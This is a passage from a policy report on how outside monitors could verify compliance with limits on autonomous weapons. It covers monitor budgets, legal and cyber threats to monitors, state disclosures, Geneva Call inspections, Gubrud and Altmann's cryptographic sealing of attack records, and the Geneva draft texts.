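The Mine Ban Treaty's support unit had a budget of CHF 775,684 for 2025. The full monitor would cost about 4.5 times as much, and the pilot about 1.6 times as much. The unit has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff, who advise governments and support their meetings, so it doesn't need a laboratory or fifteen country researchers.

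Staff pay affects the total cost far more than anything else. Editors, country researchers and engineers account for about three-quarters of the full monitor's costs before administration. Doubling the price of every satellite image would add only about 3 per cent to the total. If the editors worked half-time, the total would fall to about CHF 2.6 million. If each editor instead cost as much as a post in the treaty unit, about CHF 215,000 including travel and activities, the twelve editors alone would cost CHF 2.6 million.

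Landmine Monitor probably spends less on its team than these figures suggest, because member organisations such as Human Rights Watch contribute their own experts. A new monitor could also save money by using another organisation's office. The cluster munition treaty's support unit has an approved budget of CHF 497,138 a year, and its host, a demining centre in Geneva, also gives it free premises, accounting and other services worth CHF 138,037 a year.

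Under a 25 per cent cap on each donor's share, the full monitor would need at least four donors, each giving about CHF 870,000 a year. That is more than the 24 contributing states together gave the Mine Ban Treaty's unit in 2024. The pilot's donors would each have to give about CHF 307,000, which seems more realistic for a start. The pilot could still follow purchase notices and public claims in a handful of countries, but it would have to choose carefully which wrecks to test.

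### Bans, sanctions, lawsuits and hacking

The legal and security costs, which may look high for an organisation that mostly publishes reports, reflect what governments and powerful individuals have done to existing monitors.

Russia labelled Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in 2021 and an "undesirable organisation" in 2022. It added Yale University to the undesirable list in July 2025 and Human Rights Watch that November. Russians who work with an undesirable organisation or send it money risk prosecution. The label does little harm to analysts outside Russia, but it frightens off the witnesses and local researchers whom anyone monitoring Russian drones would need.

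In September 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the three Palestinian human rights groups that later lost their YouTube channels. The groups had supported the International Criminal Court's investigation of Israelis. The sanctions freeze any assets the groups have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them, so American foundations can't fund them and foreign banks may close their accounts to avoid trouble.

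Lawsuits can be costly even when they fail. In 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the Wagner mercenary group, sued Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, for libel in London over posts that linked to reports about Wagner. He sued Higgins personally, not the organisation. The court threw out the case in 2022 after Prigozhin's lawyers withdrew, but Higgins was left with costs of about £70,000. That September Prigozhin admitted he had founded Wagner.

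Hackers have targeted both monitors and official inspectors. In 2019 attackers sent Bellingcat investigators fake security messages to get the passwords to their encrypted email accounts. A year earlier, Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers with a car full of equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network in The Hague. A break-in at a military AI monitor could expose the soldiers and engineers who had talked to it, and they would face far worse than a libel suit. It could also let an attacker alter the files from a captured drone before anyone outside the organization had a copy.

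## What would states have to disclose for outside monitoring to work?

With funding, monitors can run a laboratory and hire lawyers, but only governments can give them access to an army's approval files, software records and strike logs. Proposals for what governments should provide range from a few pages a year to a sealed record of every attack.

### A few pages a year

Members of the 1977 Protocol already produce legal reviews of new weapons that outside monitors would want to read, but they seldom publish the findings. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". If military lawyers find the weapon lawful only in some circumstances, they can attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

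States could publish more legal reviews of weapons than they do. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, a US Army journal, printed the legal review of a combat shotgun. Little about a shotgun is secret, but a proper review of a drone that recognises vehicles would discuss how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, which no army wants an enemy to know.

A government could withhold the error rates and still report the outcome every year, much as members of the Mine Ban Treaty declare their stockpiles. The entries below are invented.

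| Entry in the report | Example | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Loitering munition, 12 kg | Photographs, wreckage |
| Who can select targets | The operator only | Manuals, brochures, recovered software |
| Last legal review | March 2026, software version 4 | Dates of later updates |
| Conditions the lawyers set | Not for use in towns | Locations of strikes |
| Reviews this year | 14 completed, 2 weapons refused | Earlier years' totals |

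The conditions would help monitors most, because publishing them turns private legal advice into a public commitment. An investigator who found this munition's wreckage in a market square could show that the army had broken its own condition without knowing anything about the software. The version number would help monitors notice when a review may be out of date. If the manufacturer announces a new targeting mode in June, a researcher can ask whether the lawyers have reviewed the munition since March.

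Governments have exchanged military details before, under the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which is still in force. They supplied photographs of each type of weapon and, for tanks, the unladen weight and gun calibre. Altmann proposes a similar exchange for uncrewed weapons, along with inspections of bases and observers at manoeuvres. Photographs and measurements would help an investigator identify a wreck, but they wouldn't show whether a person or software picks the targets, so states would have to disclose targeting modes as well.

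### Reports on attacks that went wrong

After a strike kills civilians, outsiders need to know whether software chose or recommended the target, who approved it, how long that person took and what the army has changed since. An army can answer these questions without releasing its intelligence, provided it knows the answers. Central Command couldn't tell whether AI had assisted a particular strike in 2024, so it would first have to record AI use in its strike log.

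Monitors could also be misled if an army reported only its harmful strikes. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes, 40 of them kill civilians, and AI helped choose the target in 30 of those 40. If AI helped with 500 of the 1,000 strikes, then 6 per cent of the strikes with AI killed civilians, compared with 2 per cent of those without. If it helped with 900, the rates are 3.3 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without. The software would look more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second, so the army would also have to publish how many strikes it carried out with and without AI.

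Outsiders could do more if they took part in investigations. An army could receive their evidence, explain why it rejected any of it, and publish its conclusions by a fixed date with the secret parts removed. The US military went some way towards this when it gave Airwars coordinates for incidents in Iraq and Syria, but by late October it had not published its inquiry into the school strike at Minab.

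### Inspection by invitation

Dozens of armed groups have agreed to let Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, inspect for landmines. People from the landmine campaign set it up because rebels can't join the Mine Ban Treaty. Since 2000 it has invited armed groups to sign a separate document, the Deed of Commitment, in which they promise to give up antipersonnel mines, report on their progress and admit inspectors wherever mines may be. A group consents to inspections once, when it signs, and Geneva Call then decides when to visit.

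By the time of Bongard and Somer's 2011 review, *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, 41 groups had signed and 38 had reported. Together the groups had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines. Geneva Call had visited 29 of them, and none had refused a visit, although governments had blocked access to five others. The only penalty for cheating was publicity. Bongard and Somer both worked for Geneva Call, so this is the organisation's own assessment, but they also describe cases that went less smoothly.

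In late 2006 UN monitors reported that Puntland, a self-governing part of Somalia, had received 180 antipersonnel mines from Ethiopia. In July 2007 a Geneva Call team searched several of the army camps named in the UN report. It found only 48 antipersonnel mines, all of which Puntland had already declared, and concluded there was no evidence of a violation. The Mines Advisory Group later helped destroy those 48 and then another 460. Bongard and Somer don't explain where the 460 came from. They may have turned up elsewhere after the visit, but searching selected camps can't establish how many mines a territory holds.

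In the southern Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front admitted in 2002 that it had used home-made devices set off by pulling a string, which it thought the Deed allowed. It agreed to stop. New accusations followed in 2008, but fighting kept a team away from the sites until November 2009. The team found that someone had used antipersonnel mines in two incidents and probably in a third. It could not prove who was responsible, but thought forces associated with the Front were likely involved in one of the incidents.

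Even with consent, the inspectors arrived late and struggled to establish who was responsible. Their visits were better at clearing up misunderstandings, which will be common with autonomous weapons while states disagree on what counts as one. But signing, usually in the room where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention, gives a rebel leader some standing as a person who keeps agreements, which a defence ministry already has. The states most likely to volunteer are small ones that want a treaty and would like to shame the others.

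### Sealing the record of an attack

An inspector who examines a drone on Monday can't say what software it will run on Tuesday. Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, therefore proposed checking attacks after they happen. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban. The ban would still allow weapons that people operate remotely, but their owners would have to be able to prove that a person had chosen each target. With Altmann's later additions, the scheme works like this:

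1. The operator's console records what was on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The army keeps this record.
2. A "glass box" at the console, whose hardware and software are open to anyone, computes a short fingerprint of the record and adds the time.
3. The console sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon, which stores it with the time of firing.
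4. An international organisation collects the fingerprints during inspections or over a secure link. It does not see the records.
5. If someone questions the attack later, the organisation asks for the record, computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

The console's time must be earlier than the time of firing, or the operator's command could not have caused the shot. The console's fingerprint in the weapon's box shows that the two were in contact.

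The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, like those archivists use to protect videos. The SHA-256 method, for example, turns the word "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the computer's memory, into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file with the same string. So an army that deposits the fingerprint commits itself to one version of events without revealing it.

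Gubrud and Altmann would give the fingerprints only to the treaty organisation. If an army instead published them immediately, newspapers and monitors could keep copies, and nobody would have to trust the organisation to guard the only set. However, an enemy could then count the army's attacks each day. The army could avoid this by putting each day's fingerprints in one file and publishing only that file's fingerprint.

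Very short records need extra protection. Suppose a record contained only a time, to the second, and one of 1,000 target numbers. There would be 86.4 million possible records a day, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes and find the match. To prevent this, the army can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keep the number secret until it opens the file.

The organisation wouldn't have to open every file. Altmann suggests choosing attacks at random or following up suspicions. Suppose that 1 per cent of an army's attacks broke the rule and that the records always gave this away. The chance of finding at least one violation in 100 random records would be:

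1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = about 63%

Opening 300 records would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation, or 78 per cent if only half the offending records showed it. Outside monitors could greatly shorten the search. If they used wreckage and witness accounts to identify a set of attacks of which 10 per cent broke the rule, opening 30 of those records would give a 96 per cent chance of finding a violation, again assuming that the records showed it.

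### False records and missing ones

A matching fingerprint proves only that the army has not changed the record since the box sealed it. The record could have been false from the start. For example, a soldier might press a button at a console while software elsewhere picks the targets. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. An officer who approves every target in two seconds would produce a genuine record, although the recorded times would show the haste.

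An army might also make two records of one attack, deposit the fingerprints of both, and later open whichever record suits it. The weapon's box can expose this if it counts the shots, because there would be more fingerprints than shots. A weapon without a box leaves no fingerprint. Monitors could look for such weapons by listing the strikes they have documented and asking for the fingerprint of each, but they would first have to show whose weapon carried out each strike.

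The scheme suits a large drone that fires missiles and flies home better than it suits the small one-way drones used in Ukraine. Altmann proposes that a weapon that destroys itself send its data back before the attack so that the console could compute both fingerprints, which would leave all the evidence in one place. If jamming cut the link for the last few hundred metres, the console's records could prove that the pilot had marked a truck, but not that the drone had hit that truck.

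An army could use the same kind of seal for software that recommends targets. The system could log what an officer saw, when the recommendation appeared and when the officer approved it. After a strike such as the one at Minab, investigators could check whether the screen had displayed a warning and how long the officer took to approve the target.

### What the Geneva drafts require

The CCW's expert group adopted its text on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text for diplomats the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. He listed a definition, prohibitions drawn from existing law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and responsibility. He did not mention reports to other states, inspections or publication. His summary may have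 left out a minor clause, but earlier drafts were hardly more demanding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, said that states "should" conduct legal reviews and encouraged them to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the experts that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes reviews an obligation. The recommendation therefore added nothing for parties to the Protocol, though it might have added something for other states.

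The December draft was firmer on incidents. Under it, states "must" have effective mechanisms for investigating and reporting attacks that may have broken the law of war. But these mechanisms are "internal", so a state could comply by reporting only to its own commanders.

The same draft told states not to make, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, but let them keep a few for training. The exception came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to Reaching Critical Will, one participant complained that the draft left out that treaty's reporting duties. In September the chair removed the paragraph. He explained that some delegations found "shall" unacceptable and that "should" might dilute existing obligations, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The deletion also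 removed the obvious place for a duty to declare stocks. He shortened another paragraph so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". He identified it only by number, but it was near the end of the text, where the December draft had its rule on investigations.

The December draft didn't mention traceability, but the July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The day before the group adopted its text, the chair kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of what they meant. If that wording is included in the instrument due in 2028, armies will have to build weapons that keep some kind of record, even if outsiders aren't allowed to see it.

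The ICRC also asked for two additions that would help monitors even if states disclosed nothing. One was the ban it had already proposed on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The software in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, which are not military by nature. Under the second rule, an investigator who had the code and could show that the drone was autonomous would not need Russia's records to establish a breach.

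Campaigners' drafts mostly give more detail on what to ban than on how to check compliance. Stop Killer Robots' 2019 treaty elements, for example, concentrate on prohibitions and human control. Gubrud and Altmann went much further on compliance, proposing that states declare the weapons and programmes they were giving up and that soldiers and citizens have a duty to report violations. They also proposed that a nongovernmental body like the Landmine Monitor work alongside the official organisation and fill gaps in its reporting.

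### Why armies would object

Officers worry that the enemy would learn from what they disclose. A legal review shows where a weapon fails, and a video of an attack shows how much its camera can see. Altmann proposes that the army hand over the record once it no longer affects the fighting, months later but probably not much more than a year. This protects the plan of a particular attack, but an enemy can still learn from an old video if the army still flies the same drone. Showing videos only to vetted inspectors would reduce the risk, but outside monitors would then have to take the inspectors' word.

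Any system that collects data from every console is also a target for hackers. Stolen fingerprints would be only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann note, but the times stored with them would show how often an army attacked. Someone might also tamper with the box on the weapon before delivery, although an open design would let the army's engineers compare the box with the published plans.

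Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, which is plausible for an aircraft that costs millions. But Russia and Ukraine build small attack drones in enormous numbers, some for a few hundred dollars each. Gubrud and Altmann's original scheme would register every remotely operated weapon and periodically inspect its box. For cheap drones, a box on the console may be all that is practical.

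Armies are likely to object most strongly that cheating is easy. A rival that has promised to keep people in control can break the promise by changing a setting. If its drones then keep hitting targets through jamming while the honest side's drones lose contact with their pilots and crash, the honest side loses battles. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann answered that a potent autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. That may still be true of swarms built to attack warships. It is less convincing now for small drones, since the one that hit Zaporizhzhia used a commercially available computer and was itself an experiment carried out during a war.

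They also point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies gave up little by renouncing those weapons, and a drone that jamming can't stop is worth much more to them. Their better argument is that an honest army could refute a false accusation by opening a sealed record.

Good answers about verification may not win over governments that dislike the rule itself. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The government then commissioned studies of the technical problems from the National Academies, which reported in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. Altmann says that opponents of arms control have sometimes used verification as a pretext. In Geneva in September, Russia told the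 other delegations that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, a position that doesn't depend on verification. If every government sets its own standard, an inspector could have an authentic record of an attack and still have no common rule to judge it by.

Willing states could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold fingerprints of their recordings and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. He leaves open whether states would ever show the recordings to the public.
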